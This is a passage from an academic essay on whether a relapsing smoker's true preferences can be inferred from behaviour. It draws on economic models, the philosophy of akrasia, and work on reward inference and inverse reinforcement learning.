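The main objection to the malfunction view is that someone has to decide which choices are malfunctions. Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in a draft of *Harmful Addiction*, complain that Bernheim and Rangel identify a person's true interests with one state of mind and treat the other as an obstacle. Bernheim and Rangel deny that the two states are separate selves with different preferences. They argue that a person forecasts the same experiences in both states, but that the drug has distorted the forecasts in one of them. They also accept that some drug use is rational, so an observer cannot classify every relapse as a mistake.

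The smoker's record does not show whether craving is a malfunction or a preference. Suppose the attempts to quit are the malfunctions. A frightening picture on a cigarette packet, or the mood of New Year's Eve, makes the smoker buy patches regardless of preference. The next day, the smoker calmly goes back to cigarettes because H is below 16. Under this reversed model, relapse after an attempt is certain, so the six relapses are nearly four times as probable as under the original model.

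*A foundation for cue triggered behavior* gives the example of a picture of a starving child that prompts a donation. It attributes the donation to a "hot" self whose preferences gain weight at the moment of choice, and few people would call the donation a malfunction.

Bernheim and Rangel argue that the relapse is the mistake, rather than the decision to quit, and they rely on evidence other than the record of failed quit attempts. They cite research on dopamine and addicts who describe their drug use as a mistake even while it is happening. One man rushed out to find heroin although he knew it was disastrous for him. People rarely describe setting a quit date that way. Such testimony is useful, but an addict may also find it easier to blame an irresistible force than to admit to a choice.

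Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the problem of classification by using the person's own ranking of menus as the measure of welfare. Their difficulty is deciding whether the effort of resisting temptation should count. Suppose a tax of 7 units makes smoking worth −7 in commitment utility, while the temptation stays at 20. For the first smoker in the table, smoking now has a u + v of 13 and abstaining still has 14, so the smoker quits. The tax raises the smoker's welfare from 0 to 14 if only commitment utility counts, but lowers it from 0 to −6 if the effort of resisting counts as well.

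Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a tax of this kind can never help the smoker in their model, even if the government returns the revenue. Anything the smoker does under the tax was already possible without it, under the same temptation. The smoker could have abstained for −6 before the tax and chose not to. A ban could help because it removes the temptation along with the cigarette.

Part of this cost surely matters to the smoker, since fighting a craving is unpleasant even if the pleasure the smoker expects is an illusion. Bernheim and Rangel agree that cravings can both feel bad and distort decisions. But v measures only how strongly an option tempts the smoker, and a false forecast of pleasure would raise it just as real suffering would. If 15 of the 20 units came from the false forecast and involved no suffering, the smoker who quit because of the tax would be better off by 14 − 5 = 9.

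## Akrasia in philosophy: judgement, desire and resolution

Whether a craving is part of a smoker's preference depends on what kind of attitude a preference is. It could be the desire of the moment, a considered judgement or a plan made in advance. Philosophers who write about akrasia have proposed other candidates, such as the desire a person wants to act on. An observer has to choose one before an estimate of H has a definite meaning.

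### Acting against one's own judgement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia ever happens. He argues that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is available will carry on with a worse one. On this view, a smoker who relapses must think at that moment that smoking is better, and lacks knowledge of the good.

Aristotle accepted that people act against their judgement, and thought they did so in two ways, through weakness or impetuosity. Singleton, in *Akrasia*, illustrates weakness with a smoker who thinks the matter through, decides to swap cigarettes for nicotine patches, and then struggles to do it. An impetuous person acts before thinking, like a servant who runs off before hearing the whole order. The smoker in the running example bought patches, which suggests weakness, although any of the six relapses could have begun with a cigarette accepted without thinking.

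The moral philosopher R. M. Hare defended a modern version of Socrates' view, which is close to the economists' idea of revealed preference. Hare thinks that if someone does one thing when they could have done another, they must have judged it best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he explained away apparent exceptions in two ways. Either the person was unable to resist, or "I ought to quit" meant only that other people would say so. Some smokers surely fit each description. But J. L. Austin pointed out that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse", and described helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner where there was one for each guest.

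Donald Davidson explained in 1970 why akrasia can seem impossible even to people who are sure it happens. Three claims all look true, but together they look inconsistent:

1. People who want to do one thing more than another, and believe they are free to do either, will do the first if they intentionally do either.
2. People who judge one thing better than another want to do it more.
3. People sometimes intentionally do what they judge to be worse, while believing that they are free to do the better thing.

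Suppose a smoker at step 2 judges it better to endure withdrawal. The second claim implies that this smoker wants to endure it more than they want to smoke, and the first implies that they will endure it. A relapse would then prove that the smoker had not made the judgement, which contradicts the third claim.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. A detective can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. Similarly, a smoker can judge that holding out is better given everything relevant, without making the unconditional judgement that holding out is better. Davidson applies the second claim only to unconditional judgements. Akratic people base their unconditional judgements on only some of the relevant considerations. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, gives the example of someone who acts on the thought that a cake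 is delicious, rather than on its taste and its effect on health together. Davidson considers this irrational, but not self-contradictory.

The optimal-choice model cannot represent Davidson's distinction. Its expected utility corresponds to the smoker's judgement in the light of all the considerations and also determines what the smoker does, apart from random slips. In effect, the model includes the second claim without Davidson's qualification. Davidson's akratic smoker lights the cigarette for a reason, not through a random slip.

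Suppose H is 30. All things considered, continuing the attempt to quit at step 2 is worth 30 − 16 = 14. A smoker who thinks only about withdrawal values continuing at −16 and relapses, and would do the same if H were 200. We could then infer from the six relapses which considerations the smoker acted on, but nothing about H.

But the attempts, rather than the relapses, could be akratic. A smoker with H = 10 who thinks only of the benefits and the price of the patches sees a gain of 9 and buys them. At step 2 the same smoker considers everything, finds that continuing the attempt is worth 10 − 16 = −6, and sensibly abandons it. To tell these two smokers apart, an observer would have to ask each one whether, all things considered, they favour smoking or quitting. If a smoker favoured smoking, their relapses would not be akratic.

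Many philosophers think Davidson's solution leaves out the clearest cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam says without qualification that it would be best to stop, but he keeps drinking. Davidson has to deny that Sam's judgement is unconditional and, as Tenenbaum explains, must even say that Sam unconditionally judges drinking to be better. *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) concludes that Davidson has only rephrased the problem and that philosophers should reject the second claim. An observer who followed this advice would need separate numbers for a smoker's judgements and desires, and the smoker's choices would be direct evidence only of the desires.

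### Wanting to want

In a 1971 essay reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982), Harry Frankfurt looked for a person's own preference among their desires about desires. A desire to smoke is a first-order desire, while a desire to have or act on another desire is second-order. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to crave a drug, in order to understand addicted patients, but doesn't want to take it. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that leads to action, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. On this view, the smoker's true preference is the desire the smoker wants to act on.

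Frankfurt describes three addicts who have the same irresistible craving and all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and wants to act on the desire to refrain. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire to act on and follows the stronger one. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the willing and unwilling addicts equally lack control, but differ in whether taking the drug expresses the self.

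Failed attempts to quit are some evidence about which kind of addict a smoker is. Frankfurt's unwilling addict tries everything that might help, while the willing addict would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Buying patches six times is therefore strong evidence that the smoker is not a willing addict. It is much weaker evidence that the smoker is not a wanton, because a wanton may also want to stop and can plan how to do it. A wanton might buy patches on a day when disgust at smoking was stronger than the craving, and drop them the next day without feeling that anything had gone wrong. The record shows that the smoker has some desire to quit, but not that the smoker wants that desire to determine what they do.

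A smoker's response to an offer to remove the craving itself would be more informative. An unwilling addict should accept a drug that safely removed the craving, and a willing addict should refuse it. A wanton's answer would depend on which desire was stronger that day. A smoker who kept refusing would be hard to describe as unwilling. Heyman (2017) proposes a related test of free will, which addicts pass if they do not want to desire drugs and manage to stop craving them. But an unwilling smoker could fail this test by being unable to stop the craving.

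Even a clear second-order volition would not give the observer a value for H, because it shows which desire the smoker wants to prevail but not by how much. Smokers with H = 18 and H = 200 might both want their desire to quit to prevail. If the burden of withdrawal were 40 instead of 16, only the smoker with H = 200 should still think withdrawal worth enduring.

### Desires and values

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order volition is only another desire. If the smoker wants both to smoke and to quit, a desire for the wish to quit to win adds one more competing desire without explaining why this one has special authority. Someone might be as indifferent to their second-order desires as a wanton is to first-order ones. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

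Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by saying that a person can commit decisively to one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson calls that arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go on to higher-order desires. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

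Watson instead separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without thinking it good in any way. In Watson's account, people's values are the principles and aims that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. People usually begin deliberating by considering their options rather than their own desires. The smoker first asks whether quitting is worth doing, and only then wants the desire to quit to prevail.

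H should therefore subtract the enjoyment of smoking only if the smoker values it. Watson contrasts a man who gives up sex because he values something else more with a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the first man gives up something he values. Suppose better health and saved money are worth 25 to a smoker and cigarettes give 5 units of enjoyment. H is 20 if the smoker values that enjoyment and 25 if the smoker sees no value in it.

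The discomfort of an unsatisfied craving still counts in either case. But Watson observes that discomfort is a reason to get rid of a desire, and that satisfying it is only one way to do that. He also mentions cold showers and tranquillisers, and a nicotine patch would serve the same purpose.

Six attempts to quit are better evidence of a value than of a second-order volition, because Watson thinks that something which never moved a person to act would not be a value. The attempts show that something other than craving moves this smoker, but it could be guilt. Watson's examples include a person who has learned to think that divorce is always wrong and recoils from it while seeing no reason to stay married. A smoker from a strict family might similarly buy patches for years while seeing no reason to quit. If this smoker calmly and sincerely said that cigarettes were worth the risk, the attempts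 to quit, rather than the smoking, would conflict with his or her values.

### Broken resolutions

Holton thinks that philosophers have confused akrasia, which is acting against one's present judgement, with weakness of will, which he defines as giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand expected temptations. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* adds that, for Holton, people often choose without having judged which option is best. Akrasia and weakness of will can therefore each occur without the other. Singleton retells Holton's example of two men who accept the arguments for vegetarianism. One repeatedly pledges to give up meat but succumbs to steak, while the other never intends to stop. Both act against their judgement, but only the first is weak-willed, because only he gives up a resolution.

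Setting a quit date is a typical resolution. If we take the smoker's preference to be the plan made in advance, the six attempts show that the smoker planned to quit six times, and the relapses show only that those plans failed. On the other four occasions the smoker made no resolution, so those occasions don't involve weakness of will. Evidence that the quit dates were never serious, such as cigarettes already bought for the following week, would refute this reading.

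It is harder to say whether the relapses were weak-willed, because Holton allows people to revise a resolution for good reasons. In the earlier case, the disutility of withdrawal is either 10 or 25. If H is 20, abandoning the attempt on discovering that the disutility is 25 is reasonable, while abandoning it when the disutility is 10 is weak-willed. An observer has to know H to decide which relapses were weak-willed, so cannot use weakness of will to infer H.

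Alison McIntyre argues that there is always something wrong with giving in to the temptation that a resolution was meant to defeat, because a technique of self-management has failed. But she doesn't think this always makes the person irrational. Holton imagines someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. That person would do well to give in, and their failure isn't evidence that they valued going thirsty.

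Experiments reported in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that several factors affect whether people apply the term, and that neither definition quite matches ordinary usage. Philosophers also disagree about whether addiction involves weakness of will. Nick Heather thinks that addicts typically act against both their resolutions and their present judgement. Edmund Henden replies that many addicts put enough effort into quitting to succeed at almost any other task, and so do not lack strength of will.

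### A change of mind at the moment of relapse

Heather's description fits only if the smoker still thinks, while lighting the cigarette, that it would be better not to. Holton calls it "judgement shift" when temptation changes the judgement as well, so that the person hastily revises a resolution for the kind of reason it was meant to withstand. He may not have had addicts mainly in mind, since a summary of his book, on the catalogue site Douban, describes addiction as a split between what people judge best and what they desire.

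Neil Levy (2018) argues in *Addiction* that many lapses look too well organised to be losses of control over behaviour. People who have given up a drug may find the money, invent a story for their family and travel across town to get it. Drug users also respond to prices, and alcoholics still do so after a first drink. Practical Ethics' *Neil Levy on Addiction* (2014) mentions that many addicts will avoid a drug for a small financial reward. Levy concludes that these people take the drug because they sincerely judge it best on that occasion, but that they cannot control how they come to make that judgement.

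Levy's explanation starts with the same dopamine signals that Bernheim and Rangel treat as distorted forecasts of pleasure. Levy thinks they also revise a person's beliefs. An abstinent smoker runs into a friend with whom he used to smoke, and spending the evening together suddenly seems a good idea. The friend suggests their old bar, where the reminders of smoking are stronger, and the smoker's judgement shifts again. He decides that a cigarette would be best only at the last step. He reconciles this with his resolution by finding an exception it might reasonably have included, such as one for an unusually stressful day. Levy suggests that without such an excuse, the smoker might have abstained.

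In the running example, this means that H changes. Suppose the smoker judges that having quit is worth 30 when calm and 12 during a craving. If the smoker does not foresee the change, buying patches seems worthwhile in the calm state because 30 is more than 17. At step 2, the smoker relapses because 12 is less than the 16 needed to outweigh withdrawal. The smoker need not make a mistake in carrying out either decision, and the four missed opportunities may be days when the craving came first. The attempts show that the value when calm is above 17, and the relapses show that the value during a craving is below 16.

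On Levy's account, a smoker who relapses does what seems best at the time, as Socrates thought everyone does. Strictly speaking, repeatedly changing one's mind in this way is not akrasia. The account would be wrong about a relapse in which the smoker lit a cigarette while sincerely insisting that it was a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel's report of the man who rushed out for heroin looks like a lapse of this kind. Levy accepts that there are several kinds of lapse and offers his account for only some of them.

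An observer needs a further argument to prefer the calm judgement. Levy argues that the process behind the shift responds poorly to reasons, since it raises the apparent value of the drug whether or not anything relevant has changed. But he admits he can't be confident that the process is dysfunctional. Some evidence suggests that the brain responds about as strongly to cues for other rewards as to drug cues. If so, an addict's change of mind would be like that of anyone tempted by dessert.

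Resolutions may not offer much protection against temptation either. Holton thinks that a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation weaken the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention just as easily.

### Whether a disowned desire still counts

All these accounts give some attitude priority over the desire that leads to the cigarette. Nomy Arpaly doubts that a person's best judgement deserves this priority. She describes Emily, who has always thought she should finish a doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing restlessness and sadness whenever she reconsiders. If Emily leaves the programme on impulse, she acts against her judgement, but for good reasons that she left out of that judgement. Arpaly considers a best judgement "just another belief", and Emily's fits badly with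 everything else she believes and wants.

A smoker could be in Emily's position. An eighty-year-old who has absorbed decades of health warnings may judge that quitting is best, while giving too little weight to the daily pleasure of smoking with old friends. The relapses might then fit the smoker's reasons better than the resolutions do. Defenders of the traditional view reply that ignoring one's own conclusion is a defect in reasoning even when it turns out well. An observer could agree that the smoker is irrational in this way without agreeing that the conclusion shows what the smoker most values.

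Frankfurt himself says that the unwilling addict's desire for the drug is literally the addict's own, even though the addict disowns it. Savulescu and Foddy go further in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*. According to a summary by the philosopher Stephen Kershnar, they regard addictive desires as ordinary strong appetites and argue that we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them.

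People can also be wrong about what they endorse. Because smoking has become embarrassing, a smoker may sincerely believe he prefers not to smoke. Visible attempts to quit may spare him some disapproval while he goes on enjoying cigarettes. Frankfurt allows for self-deception about second-order desires. Watson excludes it by definition, but this does not help an observer detect it.

Suppose buying patches earns the smoker approval worth 2. An attempt is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 even to someone certain to relapse. With α = 1 and H well below 16, the smoker would try 73% of the time instead of 27%, and the whole record would be about seven times more probable than without the approval. Secret attempts would count against this explanation.

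### Choice under reflection

Watson's cool moment suggests a way to test what someone values, which is to consider their choice under reflection, the choice they would make after thinking calmly with the relevant facts available. For the smoker, these facts would include the health risks, the usual course of withdrawal and the six earlier failures. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay who may be in denial about his health, might not choose a treatment today even if he would choose it under reflection.

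The test works best when one mood is clearly the exception. Watson considers desires that briefly influence a person's judgement, which then returns to what it was. Afterwards, the person regrets having been influenced and thinks it wise to guard against such desires. An observer can then reasonably disregard the temporary judgement.

An addict may alternate between reflection and craving for years. *Addiction as a disorder of belief* (2014) describes judgements about what is best that keep shifting back and forth as a person moves between contexts. Each state then comes both before and after the other, and a smoker in the middle of a craving may regret the resolution as sincerely as he later regrets the cigarette. Calling only the calm state reflective assumes that craving distorts judgement, which is part of what the test was meant to find out. The calm smoker may also be missing a relevant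 fact, which is how bad withdrawal feels, and he may be calm because he has just had a cigarette.

Averaging the two states doesn't help, because the average depends on how the smoker spends the day. If H is 30 when the smoker is calm and 12 during a craving, the average favours quitting (is above 17) only if the smoker is calm more than about 28% of the time. A week of parties, with more cravings, could reverse the answer without changing what the smoker thinks in either state.

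A smoker who would accept a cure for the craving both at breakfast and with a lit cigarette in hand gives the observer firmer evidence of their preferences, because their answer is the same at both times. Not every smoker will be so consistent. Watson suspects that a person whose standpoints are split severely enough has no standpoint at all, in which case there would be no single H to infer.

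## Why the smoker's behaviour fits several models at once

There may be no single H to infer, but an observer can still compare how well the models fit the record. The table lists the values of H inferred from the same ten opportunities under the earlier models. It also shows how probable the record is under each model, relative to the optimal-choice model, with α = 1 and the best-fitting H.

| Model | H that fits the record | Probability of the record, compared with optimal choice |
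|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice, known costs | Well below 16 | 1 |
| Sophisticated present bias, k = 1 | Almost anything below 32 | 1 |
| Random temptation | 31 to 36 | 2.4 |
| Hot mode in 80% of attempts | Above 21 | 2.9 |
| Withdrawal easy in 15% of attempts | 16.7 to 25 | 4.1 |
| Naive present bias, k = 1 | 27 to 32 | 4.5 |
| Attempts triggered by cues | Well below 16 | 11 |

The table has no row for Levy's smoker because this smoker's judgement shifts. H is above 17 when the smoker is calm and below 16 during a craving.

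The reversed model, in which cues make a contented smoker buy patches, fits best. This is partly because the observer can set its trigger rate to match the record exactly, with attempts on 60% of opportunities. But its advantage over naive present bias, 11 to 4.5, is small. An observer who had thought naive present bias thirty times more plausible than the reversed model would still think it about twelve times more plausible after seeing the record.

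### How much depends on the noise parameter

The naive model's lead over optimal choice depends heavily on how noisy the observer thinks people are. With H = 28, the naive model fits 4.5 times better at α = 1 and about 90,000 times better at α = 3, but at α = 0.5 a contented optimal chooser fits about three times better.

The smoker behaves the same way in all three comparisons, but the rate at which a contented smoker buys patches by mistake changes. It is 38% at α = 0.5, 27% at α = 1 and 5% at α = 3. Six such mistakes in ten opportunities would be unsurprising at a rate of 38% but extremely unlikely at 5%.

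The record is little help in choosing α. Suppose the observer gives each model the α that best fits the record. An optimal chooser with α close to 0, who would hate to have quit, starts an attempt about half the time and always relapses. This gives the record a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. No model with the same chances at every opportunity can give the record a higher probability than 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 1 in 837. The naive model can come as close to that limit as we like, but this makes the record only about 1.2 times as probable as it is under the optimal model.

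A longer record would help rule out the optimal-choice model. With known costs, an optimal chooser who always relapses tries to quit at no more than half of the opportunities, whatever the level of noise. If the smoker made 600 attempts in 1,000 opportunities and relapsed every time, the factor of 1.2 would grow to more than 500 million.

It would not settle H, however. Suppose an observer has watched so many identical smokers that the probabilities are certain: they try on 60% of opportunities, and 80% of attempts end in relapse. At least four kinds of smoker behave in exactly this way:

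- a smoker with H = 14.6, whose attempts are mostly triggered by cues and who quits only by mistake
- a smoker with H = 17.0, for whom withdrawal costs 10 in a fifth of attempts and 25 in the rest
- a smoker with H = 23.0, who enters the hot mode in four attempts out of five
- a naive smoker with k = 1 and H = 29.1

The first three have α = 1 and the last has α = 0.96. Even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one preference, which is a failure of identification.

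### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The four smokers differ both in what they value and in how they turn values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent the values as a reward function and call the process that turns it into behaviour a planner. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

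Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any observed behaviour there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. A smoker with such a planner would buy patches and relapse in the same pattern whether H was −1,000 or 1,000.

Nobody would take that planner seriously, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, they argue, some absurd explanations are among the simplest of all. For the smoker, these would be:

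- The smoker values nothing and acts out a fixed pattern.
- The smoker values each act at the moment of doing it, including buying the patches and then lighting the cigarette.
- The smoker hates each of these acts and always does what he or she hates most.

Any explanation that reproduces the smoker's behaviour does so by running its planner on its reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations are simple because they need very little beyond that description. The shortest description may well contain the number 30, but its being short doesn't show that this number is what the smoker values.

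Choosing the simplest model also fails to distinguish a preference from its opposite. We can reverse every sign for the naive smoker with H = 30, so that patches are worth 1, withdrawal is worth 16 and having quit is worth −30. If the planner then picks the worst option instead of the best, the two reversals cancel out. The smoker acts exactly as before, and the description is barely longer than the original.

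The last step of the argument is less secure because it requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their main reason is that a sensible account must specify every bias in detail. For example, it would have to include how irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and change their minds when they hear an argument. The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and some contrived language would make the sensible explanation the shortest.

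But the observer has a problem even without the conjecture. If the sensible explanation were as simple as its opposite, simplicity would give no reason to choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what approximately rational behaviour looks like or which rewards are likely, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One that applies to the smoker is that people seldom set a quit date unless they want to quit.

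### When the observer knows the bias

Skalse and Abate show that the observer would not generally be able to work out what the smoker would do without the bias, even if psychological research had supplied those assumptions by establishing that the smoker is naive, with k = 1 and a known α.

The results cover tasks that end after a limited number of steps, and people who make softmax errors and are naive, sophisticated or resolute. Theorem 8 compares two ways of discounting. If they give different weights to at least one delay that could arise, there is a task in which every reward function has an alternative that leads to the same behaviour under the first kind of discounting but different behaviour under the second. An observer who sees only the first behaviour can't tell which of the two reward functions the person has.

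That theorem guarantees only one troublesome task, which might be an unusual case. Theorem 9 covers nearly all tasks, provided the person can make some later, non-final situation more or less likely by acting differently, as the smoker does by buying patches. However, it requires a more specific difference between the two kinds of discounting, which must give different weights to a one-step delay relative to the present. With k = 1 that weight is 0.5, and without discounting it is 1, so the theorem applies to the smoker.

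The table shows how this can happen. Both smokers are naive with k = 1, and both plan as if they would not slip later.

| | First smoker | Second smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of buying patches | −1 | 1 |
| Utility of withdrawal | −16 | −1 |
| Utility of having quit (H) | 30 | 0 |
| Value of trying, seen from step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of going on, seen from step 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without present bias | Quit, for a total of 13 | Buy patches and keep smoking, for a total of 1 |

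The two smokers assign the same values to their options at the moment of choice, so they behave identically at any α. The second could be the smoker who buys patches for other people's approval. Curing present bias would make the first smoker quit but would not change the second's behaviour. The running example avoids this ambiguity only because the observer is told that patches cost 1 and withdrawal costs 16.

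Economists reached a similar conclusion by another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews proofs from the 1990s and 2000s, including those of Rust and of Magnac and Thesmar, about people who choose optimally given influences that an observer cannot see. Even when people choose this way, the observer cannot infer their preferences, beliefs and discounting all at once from their choices. The observer can infer only how much better one option is than another in each situation, with present and future benefits combined, from how often people choose each option.

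Economists usually get round this by assuming that they know the discount factor, what people believe, and the utility of one action in every situation. In the running example, that action is smoking as usual, with a utility of 0. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong utilities.

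In an extreme case, the utility of each action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For a smoker who tries to quit 60% of the time and relapses in 80% of attempts, buying patches is worth −0.51 and not buying them −0.92, while relapsing is worth −0.22 and enduring withdrawal −1.61. At α = 1, an optimal chooser with these utilities reproduces the smoker's behaviour exactly, yet the utilities don't represent any plan to quit or benefit from quitting. So if the costs are unknown, no pattern of attempts and relapses can refute optimal choice, although a long enough record could if they were known.

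### What Bob would do in other circumstances

Utilities that fit the smoker's behaviour equally well in one setting can lead to different predictions in another, so observing the smoker in several settings should help distinguish them. A second setting might be a clinic where withdrawal is milder. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two settings are enough to identify a noisy optimal chooser's utilities, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. Some predictions are also possible without fully identifying the utilities.

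Steinhardt and Evans's Bob, who would keep smoking even if a perfect treatment existed, shows the limits of this strategy. The theory that he values smoking predicts his choices correctly in a wide range of hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans claim that standard methods would not find his true values even with unlimited data from random situations of this kind. People who doubt that Bob values smoking rely on their experience of addiction, which is hard to turn into a formal assumption.

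Bob might prefer to smoke even if he believes otherwise, especially if he would choose cigarettes in every situation. But he may refuse to quit because he is in denial about the risks or wrongly believes that he would inevitably start again. His choice after someone corrected those beliefs would be better evidence of what he values.

The case is harder if Bob has accurate beliefs and refuses the treatment whenever he craves a cigarette, and he craves one nearly all the time. The observer then faces the earlier problem of whether to trust what Bob chooses when calm over what he chooses when craving, and more hypothetical choices of the same kind will not solve it.

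### When a slightly wrong model is good enough

These results concern what an observer can never rule out, but in practice an approximate model might be enough to get H roughly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study when a small error in the model of behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

When actions can vary continuously, like pressure on a brake, an observer can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person's true behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model. The proof of this relies on changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer has seen, and real biases are unlikely to match those actions so precisely.

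Their second theorem is more encouraging. On average, the squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that the probabilities of actions change with the reward in a regular way (the technical condition is strong log-concavity). In particular, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found the predicted pattern in simulations and in a computer game about landing a spacecraft. For the game, they blended a model of how ten people played into a near-optimal model. The larger the human model's share, the more accurately they could infer where the players were trying to land.

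The smoker does not meet the condition. In the optimal-choice model with α = 1, the chance of an attempt is 0.27 at H = 0, falls to 0.22 at H = 15 and rises to 0.68 at H = 18. It dips at H = 15 because the smoker might go through with withdrawal by mistake, which makes buying patches slightly riskier. Mistaking a naive smoker for an optimal chooser is not a small error either. With H = 28, the naive smoker relapses in 88% of attempts, while an optimal chooser would relapse in about one in 160,000. Hong and colleagues also assume that unlimited ambiguity is not a problem and that only one reward fits best, so their theorem does not rebut Skalse and Abate's.

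Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, argue that biases can make preferences easier to infer. They simulated people with various biases in small random environments and gave the observer inferring their rewards a correct model of each bias. For all but one kind of bias, behaviour at some strength of the bias revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead all merged in much the same way. Short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed that preference.

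A failed attempt to quit can narrow the range of H more than a successful one. If a rational smoker quits at the first opportunity, we learn only that H is above 17. If a smoker known to be naive, with k = 1 and no random slips, tries to quit and fails once, we learn that H is between 27 and 32.

The benefit depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as a noisy optimiser could be worse than ignoring the behaviour. The same happens in the earlier comparison of naive and optimal smokers, which used five values of H. If the true value is 28, an observer who ignores the record gives it a probability of 20%, while one who assumes the smoker chooses optimally gives it a probability near zero.

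In their simulations, getting the kind of bias right was often enough, even if its strength was wrong. The same is plausible for the smoker. If k is really 1 and H is 28, an observer who assumes k = 0.5 will estimate H at about 24, and one who assumes k = 2 will estimate it at between 32 and 48. Both are wrong about H but still conclude correctly that quitting is worthwhile. Taking a naive smoker for a sophisticated one would mislead an observer more, because the attempts to quit would then look like mistakes.

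### Learning the bias from behaviour

An observer who doesn't know the bias might try to learn it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), the source of the example about the student who missed a deadline, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes across a grid. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person plans almost optimally.

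Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, assuming perfect optimality scored 67% and assuming softmax errors scored 80%. Learning the bias scored 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when people were assumed to be near-optimal instead. The neural network used for learning was an imperfect planner, so for people who really were optimal, the learning methods scored about 87%, against 98% for an exact model.

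Shah and colleagues also tested how much the assumption of near-optimality contributed. They normally trained the network to imitate optimal planners before showing it any biased behaviour. When they skipped that step, its score for learning what people wanted fell to about 3%. Yet for people who planned optimally, the network trained without that step predicted actions in new grids more accurately (72% against 64%).

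An observer could apply this approach to the smoker by studying tasks in which the goal is not in dispute, such as meeting a deadline at work, and assuming that any bias found there also affects smoking. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The assumption is especially doubtful for nicotine, because a hot mode triggered by cues might never appear at work.

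The smoker may also still be learning about withdrawal or about which methods help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. The first may use any method of learning that shrinks the average loss from not choosing the best option towards zero. This learner's choices eventually reveal which option is best, but not by how much. Someone who always picks the same option might value only that one or might be indifferent between them all.

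The second kind of learner keeps making softmax errors while their estimates of each option's value approach the truth. These errors help an observer because the learner mistakenly chooses an option more often when it is nearly as good as the best one. If the observer knows α, they can recover the relative values by counting the person's choices, with an average error that shrinks over time.

For smokers who relapse in 80% of attempts, the counting rule implies that continuing at step 2 is worth about 1.4 less than relapsing, which leads to an estimate of about 14.6 for H. The estimate is the same for all four smokers who try and relapse equally often, including the naive smoker whose H is 29.1. That smoker would relapse just as often even if they knew exactly what withdrawal and quitting are worth.

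## Evidence that separates the models: forecasts, commitments and payments

Smokers who try to quit and relapse equally often can still differ in what they expect from an attempt and in what they would pay to change its outcome. An observer may therefore be able to tell them apart by asking questions and offering payments.

### What each kind of smoker expects and wants

The table shows six smokers from the earlier examples. The deposit is money that the smoker loses by relapsing.

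| Smoker | Expected chance that an attempt succeeds | Would put down a deposit | Wants to be free to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice, H well below 16 | Almost none, correctly | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal easy in 15% of attempts, H = 20 | 15%, correctly | No | Yes |
| Naive present bias, H = 30 | Almost certain, wrongly | Sees no need for one | Does not care |
| Sophisticated present bias, H = 30 | Almost none without a deposit, correctly | Yes | No |
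| Hot mode in 80% of attempts, H = 25 | 20%, correctly | No | No |
| Random temptation, H = 33 | 20%, correctly | No | No |

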